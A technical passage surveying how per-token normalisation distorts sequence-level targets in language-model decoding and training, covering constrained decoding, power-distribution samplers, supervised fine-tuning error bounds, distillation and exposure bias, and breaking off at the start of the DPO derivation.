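Some decoding rules are easy to state for a whole response, such as "never write invalid JSON" or "favour responses with high probability". Software usually applies them one token at a time and rescales the next-token probabilities to sum to 1 at every step. This rescaling gives responses different probabilities than applying the rule to whole responses would, even when the rule can be written exactly as a product of one factor per token.

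Write $u(a \mid s)$ for the score that a rule gives token $a$ after prefix $s$, before any rescaling. If the rule forbids some outputs, $u$ is $\pi(a \mid s)$ for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one. If the rule sharpens the distribution, $u$ is $\pi(a \mid s)^\alpha$ with $\alpha > 1$. Local normalisation divides each score by $c(s) = \sum_a u(a \mid s)$, whereas global normalisation rescales only the product of the scores. The two results therefore differ by the product of the local normalisers:

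$$P_{\text{global}}(y) \propto P_{\text{local}}(y) \prod_{t=1}^{T} c(x, y_{<t})$$

The token-level and sequence-level targets agree only if the product of the per-token normalisers is the same for every possible response. Zhang found the same condition for token targets built from ordinary advantages. Otherwise, normalising each token separately gives too much probability to responses for which this product is small.

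### Output constraints

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the error with a model that writes three random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The constraint requires exactly one bit to be 1. The valid strings 100, 010 and 001 are equally likely under the model, so each should have probability 1/3.

Token-by-token masking removes only tokens that make a valid string impossible. Both 0 and 1 are possible first bits, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 1, the other two bits must be 0, so 100 has probability 1/2. After a 0, the string can be either 010 or 001, each with probability 1/4.

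The local normalisers account for the difference. Their product is 1/4 for 100, where the mask removes half the probability at two steps, and 1/2 for the other two strings, where it does so at one step. Multiplying each string's masked probability by this product gives 1/8 in all three cases. An exact sampler would instead weight each first bit by the chance that the remaining bits complete a valid string, which is 1/4 after a 1 and 1/2 after a 0, so it would start with 1 only a third of the time.

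The error grows with string length. With ten bits, masking still gives probability 1/2 to the string that starts with 1 and only 1/512 to the string that ends with 1, although the correct value for both is 1/10.

Masking invalid tokens is still the standard way to make models write valid JSON or code, because it adds little computation, while sampling complete responses until one is valid can take too many attempts. However, the usual mask permits any token that could lead to a valid output, however long, so a model can keep opening brackets until it reaches its token limit and the output ends unfinished.

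### Correcting the error with weights and resampling

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps the masked distribution as a source of candidates and corrects its errors with weights. It writes several candidate responses, or particles, in parallel:

1. Extend every candidate by one token, drawn from a proposal distribution such as the masked one.
2. Multiply the candidate's weight by the token's target score divided by its proposal probability. With a masked proposal, this factor is the local normaliser $c(s)$.
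3. Resample by drawing a new set of candidates in proportion to the weights, which duplicates some and drops others. Then reset the weights to be equal.
4. At the end, draw one finished candidate in proportion to the remaining weights.

In the three-bit example, candidates that become 100 are twice as common as those that become 010 but receive half the weight, so the errors cancel. The cancellation is exact only with infinitely many candidates. With a finite number, a poor proposal can leave no good candidates to duplicate.

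Dang and colleagues improve the proposal in two ways. Both methods represent the constraint as a finite automaton, a machine whose state records how much of the required structure is complete. Globally constrained decoding (GCD) works backward through the automaton to find the states that can still reach a valid end within the remaining tokens. It then masks every token that leads to any other state, which guarantees a valid output within the token limit. But GCD doesn't correct the three-bit example, because both first bits can still lead to a valid string.

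Probabilistic GCD (P-GCD) also estimates how likely a valid ending is. It uses a hidden Markov model, a simple text model with a limited number of internal states, trained on two million samples from the language model. Combining this model with the automaton gives the exact total probability that the hidden Markov model assigns to all valid completions. These totals are only as accurate as its approximation of the language model, but the SMC weights correct for the remaining mismatch.

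Dang and colleagues tested the proposals with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Spider, where the model turns questions into SQL queries. With a single candidate, ordinary masking was correct 59.8 percent of the time and P-GCD 56.2 percent. With eight candidates, accuracy rose to 67.2 percent for masking and 69.1 percent for P-GCD. Most of the gain over single-candidate masking thus came from weighting and resampling, and using P-GCD as the proposal added about two points.

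On 1,000 function-calling tasks, in which the model must write a JSON instruction to a piece of software, masking reached 69.7 percent accuracy with 16 candidates, and the largest version of P-GCD reached 71.6 percent with the same number. Masking produced invalid output in 4.6 percent of cases, while GCD and P-GCD never did, so part of the gap comes from unfinished outputs. Accuracy also measures distortion only indirectly, since two very different distributions can give equally many correct answers.

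GCD took 1.10 times as long as unconstrained decoding to generate text, about the same as masking, which took 1.08 times as long. P-GCD took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

### Temperature and the power distribution

Temperature is the usual setting for making a model's output more or less random. Decoding at temperature $\tau$ raises every next-token probability to the power $\alpha = 1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below one therefore favours likely tokens. The whole-response counterpart is the power distribution,

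$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed it as a way to improve a model's reasoning without training, and proved that lowering the temperature does not produce it. To see why, take a token $a$ after prefix $s$ and let $z$ run over the possible completions. The power distribution gives the token the weight

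$$\sum_z \pi(a \mid s)^\alpha\, \pi(z \mid sa)^\alpha = \pi(a \mid s)^\alpha\, \zeta(sa), \qquad \zeta(sa) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid sa)^\alpha.$$

Temperature sampling gives a possible next token $a$ a weight of only $\pi(a \mid s)^\alpha$. A token's probability is the total probability of the responses that pass through it, so this weight is a power of a sum, whereas the power distribution uses a sum of powers. The two weights differ by the factor $\zeta$, and the rules agree only if $\zeta$ is the same for every possible next token. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) derive the same decomposition in *Scalable Power Sampling* and note that the two rules always agree on the final token, when nothing remains to complete.

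The factor $\zeta$ measures how concentrated the completions are. It equals 1 if only one completion is possible and $1/N^{\alpha-1}$ if there are $N$ equally likely completions. It is an instance of the lookahead value, with the response's own log-probability as the reward.

Suppose the first token is $a$ with probability 0.4 and $b$ with probability 0.6. Token $a$ has one completion, and token $b$ has six equally likely ones, so each response that starts with $b$ has probability 0.1. With $\alpha = 2$, temperature sampling picks $a$ with probability $0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31$. The power distribution picks $a$ with probability $0.16/(0.16 + 6 \times 0.01) = 0.73$.

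If b had 600 completions instead of six, the probability of a would exceed 0.99 under the power distribution but stay at 0.31 under temperature sampling. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) state in *Reasoning with Sampling* that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token responses.

Ji and colleagues use a toy arithmetic problem to show why the power distribution might help reasoning. A model plans with probability 0.4 and guesses with probability 0.6. Planning gives the right answer 95 percent of the time and guessing 55 percent, so ordinary sampling is right 71 percent of the time. With $\alpha = 4$, temperature sampling raises the probability of guessing to 0.835 and accuracy to 74 percent. Sampling from the power distribution with the same $\alpha$ makes planning more likely than guessing, because planning leads to the single most likely response, and raises accuracy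 to 86 percent.

The benefit depends on likely responses being correct. In the earlier example, suppose the six completions of b are different wordings of the right answer and a leads to a wrong one. The chance of a right answer is 0.60 under ordinary sampling and 0.69 under temperature sampling, but only 0.27 under the power distribution, which gives less weight to an answer when its probability is split among many wordings.

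Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give the general condition. If $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that a sample from $\pi_\alpha$ is correct, then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(\alpha)\,\big(1 - P(\alpha)\big)\,\delta(\alpha),$$

where $\delta(\alpha)$ is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones, both under $\pi_\alpha$. Further sharpening helps when $\delta$ is positive and hurts when it is negative, and the sign can change as $\alpha$ grows. In a small test on 20 competition problems, the best of five exponents differed from problem to problem. Using $\alpha = 4$ throughout cost an average of 17 percentage points compared with the best exponent for each problem. Xiao and colleagues therefore adjust $\alpha$ for each question, using the agreement among sampled answers as a substitute for knowing which are correct.

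### Samplers that aim at the power distribution

The probability $\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha$ of a given response is easy to compute up to the normalising constant. Metropolis–Hastings (MH) avoids the constant by comparing responses in pairs. Karan and Du's version builds a response in blocks of 192 tokens. The sampler writes a new block at temperature $1/\alpha$, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything from that position to the end of the block. It accepts the new version $y'$ in place of the old version $y$ with probability

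$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)^\alpha\; q(y \mid y')}{\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha\; q(y' \mid y)}\right),$$

where $q$ is the probability of proposing one version from the other. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. When the rewrites use temperature $1/\alpha$, the fraction equals the product of the local normalisers in the rewritten text divided by the product in the text it replaces. The acceptance step thus supplies the factor that temperature sampling leaves out.

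MH converges to the power distribution if it runs for long enough, but for long texts the required number of steps can grow exponentially. Karan and Du calculate that, even with ten attempts per block, the sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding for a typical 679-token answer, and the multiple grows in proportion to the length. The slowdown is even greater because each attempt has to wait for the previous one. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found that the sampler took 10 to 43 times as long as ordinary decoding.

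Zhou and colleagues keep Metropolis-Hastings (MH) but choose better positions to start rewriting from. A random position usually falls after the important decisions, such as which proof method to use, so the rewrite changes only details. Their method more often picks positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. For an idealised tree of solutions, they prove that the number of steps grows with the number of decisions in a solution, whereas with random positions it can grow with the number of tokens. The acceptance rule adjusts for how positions are chosen, so the target distribution stays the same.

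Ji and colleagues estimate $\zeta$ directly. For each of the eight most likely candidates at a given point, their method samples eight continuations and averages $\pi(z \mid sa)^{\alpha-1}$ over them. Using these averages in the exact rule introduces a bias, because the expected value of a ratio is not the ratio of the expected values. A jackknife correction removes the largest part of this bias. To save time, the practical version works on blocks of tokens and can cut the continuations short. It took 0.22 minutes per competition problem with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 2.5 minutes for MH.

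Azizi and colleagues' method, Power-SMC, runs SMC with 64 candidates. They prove that sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ is the best proposal among those that depend only on the text so far, because a candidate's weight then changes by the same factor, $c(s)$, whichever token it draws. The weights still become unequal, since $c(s)$ is smaller after prefixes where the next token is more uncertain. Power-SMC measures this inequality with the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ for weights $w_i$ that sum to one, which is 64 when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single candidate has all the weight. It checks the effective sample size every 64 tokens and resamples if it is below 32.

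Applying the full exponent from the start would make the weights diverge early, so Power-SMC raises $\alpha$ gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 76.2 percent to 74.0 percent without this ramp and to 72.6 percent without resampling. Because the candidates run in parallel, Power-SMC took only 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary decoding.

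Zhou and colleagues reran all these samplers with their own code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Sampler | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 35.9 | 50.1 | 29.0 |
| Temperature $1/\alpha$ | 62.3 | 68.3 | 33.1 |
| MH, random positions | 67.4 | 73.1 | 32.4 |
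| MH, high-uncertainty positions | 71.9 | 79.0 | 34.1 |
| Sampled continuations | 70.4 | 78.2 | 32.5 |
| SMC | 69.8 | 78.9 | 32.0 |

Lowering the temperature adds almost no computation and provides most of the improvement on MATH500. The other samplers add another 5 to 11 points, but on GPQA only one of them beats temperature sampling, by one point. Ji and colleagues also found that a majority vote over 16 sampled answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.8 percent for their own sampler.

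### Whether a closer match to the target helps

For output constraints, the exact target is the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs, so the reason to match it is clear. The power distribution is only a guess about which responses are good. Samplers that aim for it have improved accuracy, but this does not show that they match it or that matching it would help.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers do not converge at realistic budgets. With Power-SMC at $\alpha = 4$, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end of generation, all 64 candidates descended from six distinct prefixes, a problem SMC researchers call degeneracy. Raising $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 4 also hardly changed the probabilities of the sampled responses, although it changes the target a great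 deal.

The other samplers have similar problems, and in practice all three search for likely responses. As $\alpha$ grew, MH chains of 400 steps increasingly got stuck on high-probability text and accepted almost only improvements. In the method that samples continuations, the quantities being averaged can differ by hundreds of nats, so the single most likely continuation determines the average.

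To test this explanation, Talwar and colleagues replaced the SMC weights with a cruder rule. Their "best-of-$N$ with resampling" samples 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and duplicates them. They also tested ordinary best-of-$N$, choosing the finished response with the highest average log-probability per token.

They then trained a model to match the power distribution directly. With the reward $R(x, y) = \beta(\alpha - 1)\log \pi(y \mid x)$, the KL-regularised optimum is proportional to $\pi \cdot \pi^{\alpha-1} = \pi^\alpha$, which is the power distribution. The training loss is

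$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \alpha \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the frozen original model. By the earlier identity for $J(\pi)$, this loss equals the KL divergence of the trained model from the power distribution, plus a constant.

Talwar and colleagues call the method Power-RLOO, after REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline. For each token, it sums the loss terms from that token to the end of the response and subtracts the average of the same sum over the other sampled responses. The model starts from temperature $1/\alpha$, so the small set of trainable parameters only has to learn the correction $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log \zeta$. Training raises $\alpha$ from 1.5 to 4 in four stages of 200 steps each.

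The table shows the percentage of correct answers at $\alpha = 4$, with MATH500 first and GPQA second in each cell.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Temperature $1/\alpha$ | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-$N$, average log-probability | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
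| Best-of-$N$ with resampling | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, best-of-$N$ with resampling comes within one point of Power-SMC for all three models, so the exact SMC weights seem to matter little there. On GPQA, best-of-$N$ with resampling does worse than temperature sampling, but Power-SMC beats temperature sampling by less than a point on two models and scores below it on the third.

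Power-RLOO scores highest on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its 4.5-point lead on GPQA is only about nine questions, and Talwar and colleagues trained with only one random seed. On Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, Power-RLOO trails Power-SMC by three points on MATH500 and matches temperature sampling on GPQA. A closer match to the target therefore does not reliably improve accuracy.

Training on the base Qwen2.5-7B failed because the model began to write very short, degenerate answers. The power distribution itself encourages this because, relative to temperature sampling, it multiplies the probability of a response by one local normaliser per token, none of which exceeds 1. If every normaliser were 0.95, the product would be about 0.6 for a ten-token answer and $4 \times 10^{-14}$ for a 600-token solution. Talwar and colleagues argue that the approximate samplers avoid the collapse because they don't converge.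 Karan and Du's results are consistent with this, since their MH sampler produced answers averaging 679 tokens on MATH500, compared with 600 for the unmodified Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Other comparisons are less favourable to best-of-$N$. Azizi and colleagues report that Power-SMC beat best-of-64 in all six tests, by 1.0 to 12.2 points, but they drew the 64 responses at temperature 1, whereas Talwar and colleagues used a low temperature. Zhou and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They gave best-of-$N$ at least as many tokens as their improved MH sampler, and MH still beat low-temperature best-of-$N$ in five of six settings. This shows that rewriting at well-chosen points can use computation better than starting again. The higher scores don't prove that the sampler has reached the power distribution, because a better search for likely responses would also raise accuracy.

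An older experiment had already cast doubt on the value of global normalisation. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied top-$k$ decoding, which keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens at each step, and top-$p$ decoding, which keeps the smallest set of tokens with total probability of at least $p$. Both methods normally rescale the remaining probabilities at every step. The paper compared them with global versions that remove the same tokens but normalise once over whole responses. It proved that, for some models, the KL divergence between the local and global versions grows in proportion to the maximum length.

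Gareev and colleagues then generated text with Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using Metropolis-Hastings (MH) sampling to approximate the global versions. In most configurations, the global versions produced text that was less similar to human writing according to MAUVE, an automatic measure. Local normalisation gave longer and less repetitive text. Global normalisation may favour shorter text because it penalises a text for each step at which tokens are removed, and longer texts have more such steps. Gareev and colleagues concluded that the distortion from local normalisation helps these decoding methods work.

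## Supervised training on the next token and the quality of whole responses

Decoding methods take a model's next-token probabilities as given. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes them by training on demonstrations, which are example responses from people or from another model. For $n$ demonstrations, it minimises the total log loss of their tokens:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^i_t \mid x^i, y^i_{<t})$$

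The inner sum is the log-probability of a whole response, so minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the complete demonstrations. Write $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ for the distribution that the demonstrations come from. With unlimited data, SFT minimises a KL divergence between whole responses, which splits exactly into next-token terms, as Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, set out:

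$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{demo}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi_{\text{demo}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{demo}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The token-level and sequence-level objectives therefore agree. However, all the prefixes in the formula come from demonstrations, so during training the model always predicts the next token from the demonstrator's text. This is called teacher forcing. In use, the model continues its own text instead, and researchers call this difference exposure bias.

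### The worry about compounding errors

After one mistake, a model may have to continue from unfamiliar text and make more mistakes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace this argument to imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose the system errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and each step offers a reward of up to 1. An early error may lose the reward for all the remaining steps, so the expected loss can reach about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ over $T$ steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that this quadratic growth occurs in a problem with only three states.

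*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) discusses Yann LeCun's simpler version for language models. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, a response of $T$ tokens is entirely right with probability $(1-e)^T$. With $e = 0.001$, that is 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and 0.7 percent for 5,000. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) raises the same concern about SFT and argues that errors can grow faster than the response's length.

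### A guarantee that does not depend on length

These arguments start from an error rate per token. Foster and colleagues instead analyse the probabilities of whole responses, and measure the error with the squared Hellinger distance:

$$D^2(P, Q) = \sum_{y} \big(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\big)^2$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no response in common. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the average scores of $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $D$.

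Let $\Pi$ be the model class, the set of models that training could return. If $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator, the maximum-likelihood model satisfies

$$D^2 \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. A class of a million models and 10,000 demonstrations, for example, give $D \le 0.061$ with 99 percent confidence, so the average score is at most 0.061 below the demonstrator's. The length of the responses does not appear in the bound.

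The reason is clearest when the demonstrator has exactly one response to each prompt. The probability the model assigns to that response is then the probability that it answers without error. A small per-token error rate that would spoil long responses also makes long demonstrations unlikely under the model, so it raises the log loss.

The guarantee requires the model to use the same parameters at every position, as transformers largely do, because otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the length. It also requires the total score to be bounded. If every token can earn a reward and the demonstrator is random, quadratic growth can return unless the model can recover from a single mistake with little loss of reward. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer tasks. Results for language generation were also largely independent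 of length, though the pattern was less clear.

Training also sometimes fails to find the maximum-likelihood model. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested models on a path-finding puzzle by Bachmann and Nagarajan, in which several paths leave a start node and the model must write out the one that reaches a given goal. Only the first step is hard. During training, teacher forcing then reveals that step, so the model can predict the rest by following the edges. After 200,000 examples, ordinary next-token training reached accuracies of 50, 20 and 5 percent with two, five and twenty paths, which is what guessing the first step would give. With two paths, guessing adds only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats to the loss over the whole response, but it makes half the answers wrong.

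Thankaraj and colleagues then inserted a later part of the path, as a subgoal, before the hard step in some training examples. On short paths, models with the same architecture reached 100 percent accuracy, even when they answered without first writing a subgoal. The architecture could therefore represent a correct solution that ordinary training had failed to find.

*Thinking into the Future* reports a similar gain from training a model to predict several future tokens internally before it outputs the next one. Accuracy on 9×9 Sudoku rose from 12.5 to 35.5 percent. Adding extra "pause" tokens without this lookahead training left accuracy at 12.5 percent.

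### When no available model matches the demonstrator

A small model usually can't reproduce a large one exactly. When the class does not contain the demonstrator, the class is misspecified and the guarantee no longer applies. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that SFT can then return a model with a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2 T$, up to a constant maximum, no matter how much data it uses, even though the class contains a model with a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2$.

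Their construction has two tokens, a and b, three kinds of prompt and only two candidate models. This is a version with 100-token responses and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$:

| Prompt | Share of prompts | Demonstrator | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 92.97% | all a | all a | all a |
| Occasional | 6.93% | all a | all a | first token b with probability 0.2, then all a |
| Rare | 0.10% | all b | a or b at random for every token | all b |

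On a rare prompt, Model 1 has a loss of $\log 2$ on each of the 100 tokens, which averages $0.001 \times 100 \times 0.693 = 0.069$ over all prompts. Model 2 has a loss of $\log 1.25$ on each occasional prompt, which averages $0.0693 \times 0.223 = 0.015$. SFT therefore selects Model 2, even though it answers 1.4 percent of prompts wrongly, compared with only 0.1 percent for Model 1.

Model 1's failure adds to the log loss at every token but lowers a bounded quality score only once per response. The construction makes the share of occasional prompts proportional to response length. At 1,000 tokens that share is 69 percent, and SFT still selects Model 2, which now fails on 14 percent of prompts, while Model 1 still fails on 0.1 percent.

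Model 2 can make an error only at the first token, and that error does not lead to later ones. This kind of error amplification comes from the loss selecting the wrong model, so it is a different problem from exposure bias, although researchers often treat the two together.

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that if no token is more than $W$ times as likely under the demonstrator as under any model in the class, the squared error of SFT is at most of order $T \log W$ times the best achievable, plus a term that shrinks with more data. In the example, $W$ is 2. Without such a limit, SFT can fail to select an otherwise excellent model because that model gives one demonstrated token a probability near zero, even when responses are short.

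### What other losses could achieve

Replacing the log loss with another per-token loss does not remove the factor of $T$ in general. The proof uses a guessing game:

1. Each prompt is a random string of $T$ bits. The demonstrator ignores the prompt and always writes the same secret string.
2. The model has a separate component for each position, and each component stores a guess at the whole secret string. Component $t$ writes bit $t$ of its guess, unless the prompt equals the guess or the text so far contradicts it. In those cases it writes an error symbol.
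3. The best model stores the true secret in every component. It fails only when the prompt happens to equal the secret, which has probability $2^{-T}$.
4. The loss at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ bits of the secret, so training has to choose the rest of that component's guess blindly. Components often end up with different guesses, and each distinct guess adds another prompt on which the model fails.

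The expected number of distinct guesses grows in proportion to $T$, and the squared error grows with it. The theorem covers every objective that sums per-token losses over separate components, and some interactive methods that query the expert during training. It is weak evidence about real models because transformers share parameters across positions, and because an error of $100 \times 2^{-100}$ is as harmless as one of $2^{-100}$.

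A loss on whole responses can avoid the factor. The $\rho$-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapt from statistics, compares two models $\pi$ and $\pi'$ by summing

$$\tau(u) = \frac{1 - \sqrt{u}}{1 + \sqrt{u}}, \qquad u = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi'(y \mid x)}$$

over the demonstrations, and selects the model with the lowest total against its strongest rival. Since $\tau$ stays between −1 and 1, no single response can dominate. In the table's example, the rare prompts add about 0.001 to Model 1's average against Model 2, but the occasional prompts subtract $0.0693 \times 0.056 = 0.0039$, so the estimator selects Model 1. Its squared error is always within a constant factor of the best achievable, plus a term that shrinks with more data.

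The method requires optimising over pairs of models, with a product of $T$ ratios inside a nonlinear function. For simple models whose next-token scores are weighted sums of fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe. Their proof does not rule out intermediate factors such as $\sqrt{T}$. With a two-token vocabulary, learning the response in blocks of $K$ tokens reduces the factor to $T/K$, but the running time rises steeply with $K$.

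### Whether the problem is only the choice of distance

Xu and colleagues argue that the factor of $T$ is an artefact of the Hellinger distance. If KL divergence measures both the trained model and the best available model, SFT comes within a factor of $1 + \eta$ of the best, for any small $\eta > 0$ and any length. Length then affects only the estimation error, which is of order $T \log|\Pi|/n$ when all positions share parameters. They prove that this growth with $T$ is unavoidable, but prefer it to the earlier factor of $T$ because more data reduces estimation error.

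Their theorem correctly describes what SFT optimises. In the table's example, Model 2 has the lower KL divergence, 0.015 against 0.069. But the best available KL divergence in that example grows with $T$, so a bound that is a constant multiple of it is a weak guarantee. Someone who cares about how often the answers are wrong would still want Model 1.

A model can be useful even when its KL divergence over whole responses is large. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) notes that this divergence generally grows with response length. In its experiment, next-token training still produced a model with good coverage, meaning it gave good responses enough probability for best-of-$N$ sampling to find them.

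### Consequences for fine-tuning and distillation

Distillation trains a small student model on the output of a large teacher, so the student is usually misspecified. The example suggests that long demonstrations beyond the student's ability can do harm out of proportion to their number. If the trainer removed the rare prompts from the data, Model 1 would have zero loss and SFT would select it. This is a reason to filter out demonstrations that the student cannot learn, though the theory does not establish how often real datasets resemble the example.

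Distillation also has an advantage over learning from human text, because the teacher's token probabilities are available. Rohatgi and colleagues use them in a smoothed loss,

$$-\log\big((1-\lambda)\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

with a very small $\lambda$. This limits the penalty for giving a demonstrated token almost no probability and removes the dependence on $W$, but the factor of $T$ remains, with an extra logarithm. Their hardness theorem does not cover learners that see the teacher's probabilities, so an efficient method with a constant factor may still exist for distillation.

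### How errors grow in experiments

To isolate exposure bias, researchers compare a student's errors on its own prefixes with its errors on the teacher's. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a measure called excess accumulated error,

$$\frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%,$$

where $R(l)$ is the student's total next-token KL divergence from the teacher over the first $l$ tokens of its own text, and $l\,\epsilon(l)$ is the total expected without exposure bias.

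*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) plots the difference between two such totals for a student that handles images and text, using 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. The gap widened with length, but a gap between running totals widens even if each token adds the same small excess. Compounding would require the excess per token to grow.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, distilled Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b into a 4-billion-parameter student. They compared the student's next-token distributions after its own text with those after the teacher's text, and found that the KL divergence between the two increased with length. The teacher's distributions diverged in the same way. From this they argue that training the student on its own text, known as on-policy distillation, has a "reversed" exposure bias, because the teacher gives poor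 guidance on flawed text.

The measurements only partly support this, because two correct solutions with different wording would also lead to different next-token predictions. Wang and colleagues also found that the student gave its own tokens higher probability than the teacher did, but this must be true on average, since the mean log-ratio over the student's own samples is a KL divergence and cannot be negative.

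Their remedy lets the student generate text until the teacher assigns too low a probability to a step, with a more lenient threshold where the teacher's predictions are uncertain. The method then returns to the point just before the sharpest drop in probability, and the teacher continues from there. The training example keeps the student's mistaken steps and adds the teacher's correction after them, so the student is also trained to recover from mistakes. Reasoning scores rose by about 3 percent on average.

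Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, provide more direct evidence that a model's own errors cause further ones. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of a flawless run dropped below one half within 15 turns. If accuracy per step were a constant $p$, a model would have an even chance of completing $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps without error, which is 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 percent.

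To separate the effect of errors from that of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. More mistakes in the history led to lower accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate after an error-free history, but they too became less accurate when the history contained mistakes.

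### Objections that models recover

In the same experiment, Qwen3 models that reason before answering kept a stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. The second is that the history left out their earlier reasoning, so each turn started fresh. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason first, which supports the second explanation. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

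*Beyond Exponential Decay* disputes the assumption behind $(1-e)^T$ that errors are independent and equally serious. It argues that the success of a long response depends on a few key tokens. If only 50 of 1,000 tokens could spoil an answer and each were wrong 1 percent of the time, the answer would be right 61 percent of the time, whereas the original formula gives 0.004 percent. The paper also cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall later in a response, which steady accumulation of errors cannot explain.

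Training on flawed prefixes can also do more harm than the exposure bias it is meant to reduce. *S²LMR* (2026) trains a system to retrieve passages from long documents over several steps, either after correct earlier choices or after its own predicted ones. At the training length, the two versions scored within 0.04 of each other on exact matches. On longer documents, the version trained on its own predictions deteriorated faster. The system chooses passages rather than writing text, and a small error in its earlier choices rarely changes which passage ranks first, so exposure bias could do less harm than in a long chain of reasoning.

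## Preferences over whole responses and the token rewards they imply

Like supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation learns from fixed responses, but it uses them in pairs. For each prompt $x$, a person or a reward model has marked one response, $y_w$, as better than another, $y_l$. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO, 2023), trains the policy directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling new responses.

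### The DPO loss

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, retrace the derivation, which starts from the KL-regularised optimum $\pi^*$. Solving its formula for the reward gives

$$R(x, y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big).$$

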